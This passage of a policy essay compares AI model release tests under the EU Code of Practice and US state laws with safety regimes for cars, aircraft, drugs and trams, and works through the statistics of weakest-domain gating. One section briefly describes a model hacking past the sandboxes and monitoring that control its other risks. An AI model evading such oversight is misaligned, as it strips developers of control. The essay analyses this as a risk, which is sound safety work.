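The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. These duties apply to development and use as well as to release.

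The Code allows tiered release because a company may restrict a model instead of withholding it. The chapter's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and gradually widening it as monitoring results come in. The restricted version must still pass the test for each risk and for all risks combined.

Recital 6, part of the chapter's preamble, encourages companies to make this kind of repair by developing "targeted methods" that reduce a risk while keeping useful abilities. It gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities, and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. But a recital guides the interpretation of a text and doesn't normally create a duty of its own. If a company ignored this advice and stripped nearly all biology out of its model, the model could still pass. A company also couldn't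 cite the recital to release a useful model that had failed.

### The company decides first, and the regulator checks later

The company applies the test to its own model. In a report to the EU's AI Office, it explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It also has to explain how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

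The AI Office must have access to this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and then the full one up to 15 business days later. This procedure does not require the Office to approve the model first, so a model that should have been held back could reach the public before any official had read the full report.

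The regulator has more power afterwards. From August 2026, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company's list of conditions is useful here because it commits the company in advance to what would prove its decision wrong. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update its report.

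How well this works will depend on the regulator's staff. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led drafting of the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

### US state laws hold developers to their own rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Each developer must write, implement, comply with, and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both "as part of the decision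 to deploy".

The law requires the review but does not specify what result the model needs. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

State law still requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the release rule it enforces is whichever one the company chose. If a company's framework forbids release when any one domain fails, and the company releases such a model anyway, it has probably broken the law, even though the legislature never wrote a weakest-domain rule. But another company could publish a framework that averages its domains, follow it, and release a model with a very low cyber score.

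The company can also change its rule, though it must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it difficult to loosen an inconvenient rule quietly, but a company willing to be criticised can still loosen it.

New York briefly went further with a release test in the original text of the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act. The text barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation.

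This was a single test for the whole deployment, with no separate verdict for each domain. Even so, a developer could hardly have used good results in biology to offset a disastrous result in another domain. The total risk of critical harm is at least as large as the risk from any one domain, so a high risk in one domain could make the whole deployment unreasonable.

Courts often judge whether a risk is reasonable partly by what people gain from taking it, so the word "unreasonable" might have let developers argue that a model's value to medicine justified some extra danger. The original text didn't settle whether that argument would work.

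New York then removed the ban. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole original article and replaced it with duties close to California's. The new text covers smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, but no longer forbids a developer to release a model that could cause one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

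Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the same core template as the other two states' laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that its main addition is requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

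Under an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. An auditor could therefore expose a company that had ignored its own weakest-domain rule. But a company with a poor rule could pass the audit, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and doesn't judge whether the model is safe enough.

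That version of the bill also barred large developers from deploying a model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a condition for release, but a company meets it by filing the statement and paying a fee.

All three state laws currently define catastrophic risk more narrowly than the EU Code defines its four risks. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a model that coaches a human hacker seems to fall outside that part of the definition. The state definitions also leave out manipulation. A developer could meet the minimum coverage in these laws without assessing a domain that the EU would require it to assess.

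| Law | Safety test for release | Judged by risk or overall? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Every identified risk and the overall risk must be acceptable | Both | Published in 2025; a voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California SB 53 | None; large developers must follow their own framework | The developer chooses | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Overall | Repealed by the 2026 amendment |
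| New York RAISE Act, amended | None; large developers must follow their own framework | The developer chooses | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None; large developers must follow their own framework and hire an auditor | The developer chooses | Disclosure from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

A federal executive order of June 2026 deals with early government access to models. Early access can improve the evidence behind a decision, since officials may find a weakness that the developer missed. It works as a release test only if someone also sets a standard and has the power to enforce it.

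### Car ratings: the worst area caps the stars

Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, rates them from zero to five stars. In 2021, it scored each car in four areas: adult protection, child protection, protection of pedestrians and cyclists, and driver-assistance technology. Each star level required a minimum score in every area, so the area in which a car qualified for the fewest stars determined its overall rating.

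The Dacia Logan that Euro NCAP tested in 2021 scored 70% for protecting adults and 72% for protecting children, enough for four stars in each area. It scored only 42% for driver assistance, enough for two stars, so its overall rating was two stars. In 2026, Euro NCAP replaced its four scoring areas with four stages of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash.

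Euro NCAP's scoring closely resembled the weakest-domain rule, with two differences. First, it added up the points within each area, so a car could make up for a mediocre result in one test with a good result in another. OpenAI similarly weighs several tests of the same ability together. Second, Euro NCAP only grades cars and can't stop anyone from selling them, so a two-star car stays on the market and buyers decide how much the rating matters to them.

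A grade suits cars better than it suits AI models. Car buyers bear much of the danger themselves and can pay more for a safer car. Most people killed in an AI-assisted biological attack would have had no say in which model the attacker used, and a low rating might even help an attacker choose one. Crash tests are also easier to trust than tests of AI models because they are repeatable. People who want to misuse a model search for its weakest point, and they can keep trying for months after the rating comes out.

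### Aircraft: meet each requirement or show equal safety

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the design needs official approval, called a type certificate. Under section 21.21 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, the manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, or that other features compensate for any it doesn't meet and provide "an equivalent level of safety". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

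This is a weakest-domain rule that allows substitution within a requirement. A manufacturer may protect passengers from a fire by a different method from the one in the regulation, but it can't make up for inadequate fire protection with unusually good brakes. The EU Code similarly lets a company replace a listed computer security measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

Aviation regulators can also ground an entire aircraft model because of one unsafe component. In January 2013, after batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s, the FAA grounded every 787 registered in the United States. The rest of the aircraft was as safe as before, but the 787 couldn't fly safely without a sound battery. Flights resumed that spring, after Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box. The FAA had foreseen the danger. In 2007 it wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion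 batteries because its existing rules didn't cover them adequately, but those conditions didn't prevent the failures.

This approach is hard to apply to AI because it requires judging whether two protections are equivalent. Aviation engineers can compare two fire-protection systems because they know a great deal about how fires start, how materials burn, and how often parts fail. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence that a request filter and an identity check provide the same protection against a pathogen. A complete list of requirements is also much harder to write for a general-purpose model, which people use in ways its developer never considered, than for an aircraft with a defined job and a flight manual. Regulators could more easily give AI one of aviation's advantages by having an outside authority make the finding before the public uses a system.

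### Medicines: approve the drug and restrict who can get it

Drug regulators sometimes approve a medicine with one very serious danger. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can limit who prescribes, dispenses or receives such a medicine. Under a 2007 law, the strictest conditions are for effective drugs that the agency would otherwise reject or withdraw. The conditions must be proportionate to the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients' access.

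Thalidomide, the best-known case, caused thousands of severe birth defects when companies sold it as a sedative in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through a programme that required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

A drug can also enter such a programme after a failure. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, went on sale in the United States in late 2004. Its makers suspended sales about three months later, after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The drug returned in 2006 with restrictions on who could prescribe, infuse and receive it. It still carried the risk of infection, but patients who badly needed it could get it again.

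The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use, so it may accept a danger in a treatment for a disabling disease that it would reject in a sleeping pill. Similarly, a regulator might let hospital researchers use a model's riskier biology functions but deny them to the public, because the researchers have far more to gain from them. This would be a form of tiered release that weighs benefits against risks, a trade-off that the EU Code does not spell out.

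The analogy is weakest on who gets hurt. A patient who takes natalizumab accepts a risk to their own health in return for a benefit to it, and a doctor can explain both, but someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk. Most patients also have every reason to follow the safety programme, while some users of a restricted model will try to defeat it. If one patient breaks the rules, the harm usually stays small because a prescription contains a limited number of pills, whereas one person with a stolen account could attack many hospitals.

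## Should one unacceptable risk block a system that is safe elsewhere?

Crash ratings, aircraft certificates and drug approvals each suit the harms they deal with, so none of them settles what to do with an AI model that fails in one domain. A developer who wants to release such a model can claim that good safety results in biology make up for a poor result in hacking, or that the model's benefits do. The arguments for blocking release are strong against the first claim and weaker against the second. They are weaker still if the developer can disable the dangerous function and release the rest.

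### Malicious users can choose where to attack

Security engineers have long reasoned this way about locks and computer networks, and the argument carries over to AI:

1. Someone who wants to do harm can choose which of a model's abilities to use.
2. That person will choose an ability that the safeguards protect poorly.
3. The risk from malicious users therefore depends on the weakest domain, and better protection elsewhere does little to reduce it.

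The imaginary scorecard from earlier had scores of 98, 97, 96 and 61, with hacking the lowest. If 100 attackers make one attempt each, spread evenly across the four domains, 12 succeed. If they all try hacking, 39 succeed, and raising the biology score to 100 would not stop any of them.

The first premise is the doubtful one. A ransomware gang wants money and a terrorist group may want deaths, and neither can easily take up the other's work. Attackers can switch methods much more easily within a domain. Someone who wants a pathogen can try a typed request, then an uploaded file, then another language. The argument therefore best supports OpenAI's practice of requiring protection on every known route to a given harm.

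But this doesn't justify using the average, because if hackers don't switch to biology, they still face a safeguard score of 61, whatever the biology score is.

### Safety in one domain does not undo harm in another

A good safety result in biology means that a model adds little risk there. It does not reduce the risk that the model will help hackers, so the developer cannot use it to offset that risk. If hackers use the model to attack a hospital and the hospital loses its records, the model's refusal to discuss anthrax does not help the hospital.

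This is a good argument against averaging the risks, because an average lets a low risk offset a high one, but it is a poor argument against adding them. Someone who adds up the risks can agree that a low risk doesn't offset a high one and still object to the weakest-domain rule. If the harms are similar enough to add, the rule can block the safer of two models, as the earlier comparison of the lopsided and even models showed.

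### Deaths, money and rights have no common scale

For the most dangerous domains, the harms are usually not similar. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as seemingly "incommensurable", meaning that they have no shared unit. The argument from this to the weakest-domain rule is short:

1. To offset one harm against another, someone must decide how much of the first equals how much of the second.
2. Nobody has an accepted rate of exchange between deaths, financial losses and violated rights.
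3. Developers should therefore judge each kind of harm against its own limit.

*Risk management* (2019), an international standard on assessing risk from the International Electrotechnical Commission, allows an organisation to set different criteria for financial risk and for risk to human life. It allows risks to be added together only if they have a single kind of consequence, with likelihood and size stated as numbers in the same units. Ratings such as "moderate" or "severe" don't qualify. Averaging OpenAI's old ratings of Low, Medium, High and Critical would break this condition, because nobody has shown that the step from Low to Medium is as large as the step from High to Critical.

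A defender of aggregation can answer that governments routinely compare lives with money, for example when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. IEC lists the price per life saved as a possible criterion, and says a scale of "utility" can sometimes combine consequences measured in different units.

The harm thresholds described earlier can be read as implying such prices, but the prices differ. If OpenAI's definition of severe harm treats thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as equally bad, one casualty counts for about $100 million. The same calculation gives about $20 million for the company's later legal framework and $10 million for New York's original RAISE Act. Nobody wrote these thresholds as exchange rates, but a developer who needed a rate could cite any of the three as a precedent.

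The weakest-domain rule also requires some comparison between domains. Someone who sets a limit of 5 in 1,000 for a major cyberattack and 1 in 20,000 for a biological attack is treating the second as roughly a hundred times less tolerable. The rule's advantage is that they make this comparison before seeing the results, when it is harder to choose numbers that let a favoured model through.

Risks can be hard to add together even when they are all measured in deaths. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a certain loss of 1,000 lives, but a country can absorb the loss of 1,000 lives and might not recover from the loss of a million. The IEC warns that multiplying likelihood by consequence hides this difference. Rights are even harder to add up, because part of having a right is that other people can't override it just because they would gain more than the holder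 loses.

### An average rewards easy improvements

A developer with a deadline will tend to improve whatever is easiest to improve. If domain scores are averaged, a point counts the same in every domain, so the developer can pass by improving domains that were already good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it.

Suppose the imaginary model's hacking score were 40 instead of 61. Its average would be 82.75, below the bar of 85. The developer could reach exactly 85 by raising the other three scores to 100, although 60 of every 100 attempted cyberattacks would still get through.

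Under the weakest-domain rule, only the failing domain can change the decision, so developers focus their effort there. Some of that effort may go into influencing the test instead of making the system safer. A developer that could lose a whole release over one result has a strong reason to choose an easy test, argue that the model never reached the capability threshold, or remove the domain from the list. Averaging results across domains weakens this incentive because each test matters less. Under a weakest-domain rule, the remedy is probably to have outsiders choose the domains and run the tests, because developers can't be relied on to search thoroughly for failures that would block their own releases.

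### A weak domain can disable the protection of the others

The discussion so far has treated the domains as separate. If a failure in one can spread to the others, the case for blocking the system is stronger. In the earlier example, a model hacks its way past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

The danger comes from combining hacking ability with what OpenAI calls Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI doesn't fail a model for Long-range Autonomy alone. If a model has it and also reaches High or Critical in any tracked domain, staff must write a separate report on safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

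A safety score can depend heavily on shared monitoring. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen, a model refuses 80, monitoring catches 18 of the remaining 20, and 2 get through, which gives the score of 98 on the imaginary scorecard. If the monitoring goes down, 20 get through and the score falls to 80, although the model handles biology requests exactly as before. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing the monitoring raises the expected number that get through from 2 to 3.8.

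Outside AI, the IEC advises assessors to look for a common cause that could defeat several protections at once, and notes that linked risks can form cascades or loops. STRMTG, the French agency that oversees tram and metro safety, makes a similar point in its guide for operators, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Proving that each part of a transport system is safe does not prove that the whole is safe, because the parts also have to work safely together.

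The argument applies only when the model, or someone using it, can attack the company's own controls. A model can also be weak in the cyber domain because criminals can coax it into writing malware. That is a serious failure, but a criminal's new malware doesn't switch off OpenAI's monitoring. A developer could also reduce the risk to its controls by running the monitoring on separate systems that the model can't reach.

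Interactions between domains are also a problem for the weakest-domain rule, because a system that passes in four domains separately may be less safe than those results suggest. A sensible response would be to assess cyber ability and autonomy first, then retest the other domains on the assumption that the shared safeguards have failed. These two come first because a weakness in either can affect the other domains in a way that a weakness in biology does not.

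### When safety engineers accept a trade

The best precedent for aggregation is the principle of "globally at least equivalent", or GALE (in French, *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME). Under IEC's version, an organisation that accepts a higher risk must demonstrate a matching fall in others. The reasoning is that people care about the total danger they face, so they are better off if one risk rises by 2 and another falls by 3, even if the first looks bad in isolation.

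France applies the principle through a 2017 decree, which requires a new tram or metro system to be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and bystanders, as existing systems that do a comparable job. According to STRMTG, an operator may make up for a structural shortcoming with a better structural feature elsewhere, or with an operating measure such as extra maintenance. For example, a line with an unusually sharp bend might pass if trams take it slowly.

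But the French guide also limits the trades:

- An operator can't use lower risks of individual accidents, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, to make up for a higher risk of collective ones, such as a derailment or fire. Collective accidents are more severe and cause more public alarm, so they need separate examination.
- An operator can't justify the safety of a whole system by numbers alone, because too many factors interact.
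- The guide does not deal with suspicious packages, vandalism and other matters of public security.

The last limit matters a great deal for AI. French engineers use GALE for accidents, which do not target the least protected part of a system as an attacker can. The agency's guide for driverless vehicles, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), also leaves cybersecurity to a separate analysis. Neither guide supports offsetting a risk of deliberate attack against a risk of accident.

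GALE is most convincing when the same people bear both risks, the harms are of the same kind, and someone can measure the rise and the fall. Some invented trades show how quickly these conditions fail:

| Proposed trade | Same people? | Same kind of harm? | Measurable? | Does GALE support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More invoice fraud, less card fraud | Mostly | Yes | Fairly well | Yes, if the fall is at least as large |
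| More attempted hacking, but fewer successful attacks because defenders fix flaws | Largely | Yes | Partly | Perhaps |
| A new model gives more help to hackers but less help with pathogens than the model it replaces | Partly | No | Poorly | No |
| A higher risk of a pandemic, faster cancer research | Partly | Both cause or prevent deaths, but one is sudden and the other gradual | Poorly | No |

A simpler problem for a developer whose model fails in one domain is that GALE requires a *decrease* in some other risk, and a good safety score is usually not a decrease. A model that scores 98 in biology still adds a little biological risk to the world. It lowers that risk only if it replaces a less safe model or helps people defend themselves. So the developer can't use GALE to justify the failure just by showing that the model is safe elsewhere, and has to show that it reduces another risk.

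### Benefits are also lives and losses

Supporters of release usually point to the harm a model could prevent. A model that speeds up drug research may save lives, and one that finds software flaws may prevent attacks. If regulators or developers count the deaths a model might cause but ignore the deaths it might prevent, they will block some models that would have done more good than harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this argument against the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Holding a technology back creates risks too, he argued, so a rule to avoid risk can't guide a decision unless it covers the risks of both choices.

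Anderljung and colleagues agree that the overall decision to deploy should consider benefits as well as risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta's 2025 framework includes both risk and benefit assessments, and that Anthropic weighed risks and benefits when it defined its deployment standards that year.

The difficulty comes when someone tries the calculation. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 200,000 people, and that the model's medical uses save 100 lives a year. The expected loss is 20 lives, so release looks better by 80. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 200 and release looks worse by 100. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle the case. (It might settle an easier one, in which the benefits were thousands of times larger than the risk.)

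Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. They mention robust decision making, an alternative from climate planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. A developer could use it to look for a release plan that does tolerably well whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Few people have tried such methods on advanced AI, so this is only a tentative suggestion.

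The benefits argument is also often too broad, because only the benefits that a restriction would remove belong in the calculation. If a model fails on hacking safety, closing its hacking functions puts its value to cancer research at stake only if doing so would damage that research. For a model that fails in one domain, the lost benefits may be a small part of its total value.

Cyberdefence is the hard case because the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. Finding a flaw is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it. Anderljung and colleagues think this ability could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. The ability also protects and endangers largely the same people, so cyberdefence is where a GALE trade comes closest to working across a developer's whole release. Even here, the developer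 can often get most of the benefit by giving defenders access first.

### Blocked users may turn to a less safe rival

One argument against blocking a system is that people who can't use one company's model will use another's. If the other model has weaker safeguards, blocking the safer one could increase the total harm. OpenAI's policy on competitors' releases, covered earlier, includes a narrow form of this argument. Anderljung and colleagues accept a related idea, that a capability is dangerous only if access to it adds significantly to the risk people already pose without it.

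French transport regulators have faced almost the same argument. A new tram line draws people out of their cars, and trams are generally safer than cars, so an operator could claim that even a tram with mediocre safety saves lives. The regulator STRMTG excludes such gains from the safety case. It reasons that counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future transport systems, since almost any tram compares well with road travel.

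Under the exclusion, some people would die on the roads who could have been saved. It makes most sense for a regulator, which sets a standard for every operator over many years and can see the long-term effects of a low baseline. A single AI company can't stop its customers from leaving, so it has more reason to consider where they will go. But it is also the worst placed to judge that argument, because the argument favours its sales.

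The strength of the argument that blocking a system drives users to rivals depends on which users leave. Honest users who switch add little danger of deliberate attack. Malicious users who switch add danger only if the rival's model can help them about as much as the blocked one, and the first developer whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability has no such rival yet. Once a rival exists, the argument becomes stronger in that domain, but it gives no reason to relax safety standards in others.

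Repeated use also lets the total risk rise gradually, as in the earlier example of ten developers. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The French decree partly addresses the problem by requiring operators to take account of improvements in good engineering practice as well as the safety of existing systems.

### Restrict the dangerous uses, and block only if that fails

Many of these arguments become less pressing if the developer doesn't have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The scheme by Anderljung and colleagues, introduced earlier, has four levels:

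| What the assessment finds | What the developer should do | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely | Release with no extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the model's weights from high-risk parties and monitor carefully, perhaps for 12 months | An assistant that understands the scientific literature but has no new insights |
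| Some uses are dangerous and others safe | Release with safeguards that prevent the dangerous uses, and test those safeguards rigorously | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them |
| The developer can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence | Do not release; secure the model against theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

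The third row is based on the idea that danger belongs to particular uses. If the developer can prevent those uses, blocking the whole model gives up the safe uses without making anyone safer. The fourth row covers cases where the developer can't prevent them. In those cases, according to the paper, one severe risk is enough to block the model, even if it has a good record in other domains.

Established safety practice also includes a middle category. *Risk criteria* (2017), by the risk-assurance company DNV, describes dividing risks simply into acceptable and unacceptable as usually impractical, because risks lie on a spectrum and higher ones need stricter control. Many industries divide this spectrum into three bands using a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk in the top band cannot be justified. In the middle band, an operator must reduce the risk as far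 as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom band, the operator can accept the risk as it is. For UK nuclear plants, the middle band runs from the limit of 1 in 10,000 mentioned earlier down to 1 in a million.

ALARP offers a reasonable way to combine the rival rules. Each domain would have a risk ceiling, and the weakest-domain rule would apply without exceptions above it. Below the ceiling, a developer could weigh the risk each further safeguard removes against its drawbacks, including the benefits honest users would lose. For example, a company might have to add identity checks for its hacking tools but not ban them.

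A fixed ceiling on risk protects everyone else from mistakes made by the people who estimate a system's benefits. Those people often profit from its release, and the worst risks are the ones they can measure least well. Someone who strictly weighs risks against benefits would object that a large enough benefit justifies exceeding any ceiling. That may be right in principle, but applying it would mean relying on those same people's estimates.

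AI developers would need better limits before they could use such a scheme. Ziosi and colleagues draw on 2024 work by Koessler and colleagues, who criticise capability thresholds for often leaving out the circumstances that turn an ability into harm, such as who might attack and how. The review also cites Campos and colleagues, who in 2025 adapted risk management from nuclear power and aviation and argued for applying thresholds more consistently across companies. According to the review, the regulator in US aviation, rather than the manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophic failure is acceptable. If each AI company sets its own limits, the same model could fall in the top band at one company and the middle band at another.

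The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues has a similar gap. Its third and fourth rows differ in whether the developer can reduce a severe risk with "sufficiently high confidence", which the paper does not quantify. Their vaccine assistant could fall in either row, depending on whether the developer can separate its helpful abilities from its harmful ones.

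## How often would each rule block a safe system or pass an unsafe one?

A developer can apply the standard of "sufficiently high confidence" once it works out how often its tests would let out an unacceptable system (a false release) or hold back an acceptable one (a false block). Factory inspectors, who can make the same two errors with batches of goods, call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

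A weakest-domain rule keeps releases of unsafe systems rare with surprisingly little effort, but each added domain usually makes it block more safe systems. Aggregate rules can block fewer safe systems, but how safely they do so depends on whether they average scores or add up risks.

### Eight tests are no easier to get past than one

Suppose there are *k* domains. Domain *i* has a true risk *r*ᵢ, which nobody can observe directly, and a limit *t*ᵢ (the *L* of earlier sections). The system is acceptable if *r*ᵢ is below *t*ᵢ in every domain. Testers run one test per domain, and the developer releases the system only if every test shows *r*ᵢ to be below *t*ᵢ. Let α be the highest chance that a test passes a domain whose true risk is at or above its limit, and suppose the testers keep it to 5%.

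With eight such tests, it is tempting to think that the errors pile up and that an unsafe system has eight chances to slip through. It has only one:

1. If the system is unacceptable, at least one domain is at or above its limit. Say it is cyberattack.
2. The system gets out only if it passes all eight tests, including the cyber test.
3. It passes the cyber test at most 5% of the time.
4. It therefore gets out at most 5% of the time, whatever happens in the other seven domains.

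The statistician Berger proved this result in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) and published a journal version in 1982. The method is usually called the intersection-union test. *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter hosted by Purdue University's statistics department, defines the hypothesis to reject as a union (the system fails in domain 1, or domain 2, and so on), which testers reject only in the intersection, where the system passes every test.

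Berger's example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standard set nine requirements, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, resistance to fading and resistance to fire. Some requirements apply to averages and others to pass rates, and some of the measured properties are probably correlated. An inspector doesn't need to know how they are correlated, because the proof doesn't assume that errors in different tests are independent. This is useful for AI, where nobody knows how errors in a biology test relate to errors in a hacking test.

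Statisticians who run many tests often have to make each one stricter. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains that this depends on whether a drug must pass just one of the tests or all of them. If a drug counts as effective after succeeding on any one of ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, a useless drug will pass about 22% of the time. If the drug must succeed on all ten, no correction is necessary, because the extra measures don't give it more chances to pass.

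The 5% chance of passing an unsafe system is also a worst case, which Berger shows occurs when one domain is right at its limit and all the others are far below theirs. If the tests err independently and each acceptable domain has a 90% chance of passing, a system with one domain at its limit passes all eight tests 2.4% of the time (0.05 × 0.9⁷). A system with two such domains passes about 0.13% of the time (0.05² × 0.9⁶).

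This assumes that the testers have kept α to 5%. If the cyber test actually passes a dangerous model 40% of the time, the whole gate might too, however strict the other seven tests are.

### The price is more false blocks

Suppose each test passes a safe domain 90% of the time, and the tests err independently. A system that is safe in all eight domains then passes all eight tests with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the rule blocks more than half of such systems. In general, if each test passes a safe domain with probability *p*, a safe system passes all *k* tests with probability *p*ᵏ. The table includes *k* = 3 because OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for three domains, and *k* = 4 because the EU Code's fixed list has four.

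| Chance that each test passes a safe domain | Safe system passes 3 domains | 4 domains | 8 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 96% | 92% |

These figures depend heavily on how correlated the test results are. Suppose each of eight tests passes 90% of safe systems. If the results are perfectly correlated, the same 90% pass every test. If no safe system fails more than one test, the false alarms add up to 80%, and only 20% of safe systems pass all eight. Real tests probably fall between independence and perfect correlation, since they often share software and graders.

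Testing fewer domains also raises the pass rate, but a model that is unacceptable only in an untested domain then passes as often as a safe one.

Drug trials have the same difficulty. For a migraine treatment, the FDA may look for an effect both on pain and on the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Some people have suggested raising α to compensate, which the FDA calls "not acceptable" because it weakens the evidence on each symptom. The agency recommends a larger trial instead, and advises careful thought before requiring more than two such effects.

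To give a safe system a 90% chance of passing eight independent tests, each test would have to pass a safe domain 98.7% of the time. With α still at 5% and ordinary random errors, that takes about 75% more data per test than a 90% pass rate on each test would. Sometimes that much data can't be collected. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, a paper on trial design, notes that a large enough sample may be impossible for a rare disease. Laboratory studies of how much AI helps with pathogens may face a similar limit, because few people are qualified to take part.

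The 90% figure also depends on the system's true risk. Suppose the limit is 5 in 1,000 and a test's typical random error (its standard error) is 1 in 1,000. To keep α at 5%, testers can pass the domain only if the measured risk is below about 3.4 in 1,000. Systems with true risks of 2, 3 and 4 in 1,000 are all acceptable, but they pass 91%, 64% and 26% of the time, respectively. The gap between 3.4 and 5 is a safety margin, like the one in the EU Code, and better data would shrink it. False blocks fall mostly on systems close to the limit, which are perhaps the least regrettable to block.

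A planned retest may be a cheaper remedy. Suppose the developer may repeat any failed test once, with fresh data. If testers keep the same pass mark, α rises from 5% to 9.75%, because an unacceptable domain gets two chances to pass. But they can make each attempt strict enough that an unacceptable domain passes it only 2.53% of the time. Then α stays at 5%, and the chance that a safe system clears all eight domains rises from 43% to about 80%. A retest corrects only random error, so it doesn't help if both attempts miss the same kind of attack.

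Better statistical tests can also help. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a test with the same maximum false-release rate as a standard one but a better chance of passing acceptable products. But Berger's earlier report cites a theorem by Erich Lehmann showing that, under certain conditions, the simple gate has the fewest false blocks of any rule that uses no random draw and never turns a pass into a fail because a score improved. Under those conditions, a rule with fewer false blocks has to either use a random draw or sometimes fail a model because a score improved, and a developer would struggle to explain that kind of failure.

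### Most blocked systems could be safe

The share of blocked systems that are safe depends on both the error rates and how common unacceptable systems are. Suppose that, out of 100 systems, 90 are safe and 10 have one domain right at its limit. With eight independent 90% tests, the gate blocks about 51 of the safe systems and nearly all of the other 10, so about five in every six blocked systems are safe.

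If 90 of the 100 are instead unacceptable, about 94% of the blocks are correct, but about a third of the released systems are unacceptable. The tests are the same in both cases. A 5% false-release rate therefore does not mean that 95% of released systems are safe.

### An average can hide a weak domain, but a sum can't

An aggregate rule needs only one overall test, so false alarms in separate domains don't each block the system. Dickson, Durrant and colleagues make a good case for this in medicine in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* (2026), although they work for a statistics consultancy and favour the averaging method. They simulated 10,000 small trials for each of several scenarios, with two outcomes per patient. In one scenario, the treatment improved one outcome by 0.5 standard deviations and the other by 0.3, and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.4. Requiring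 success on both outcomes detected the benefit in 47% of trials, while testing the average effect detected it in 85%.

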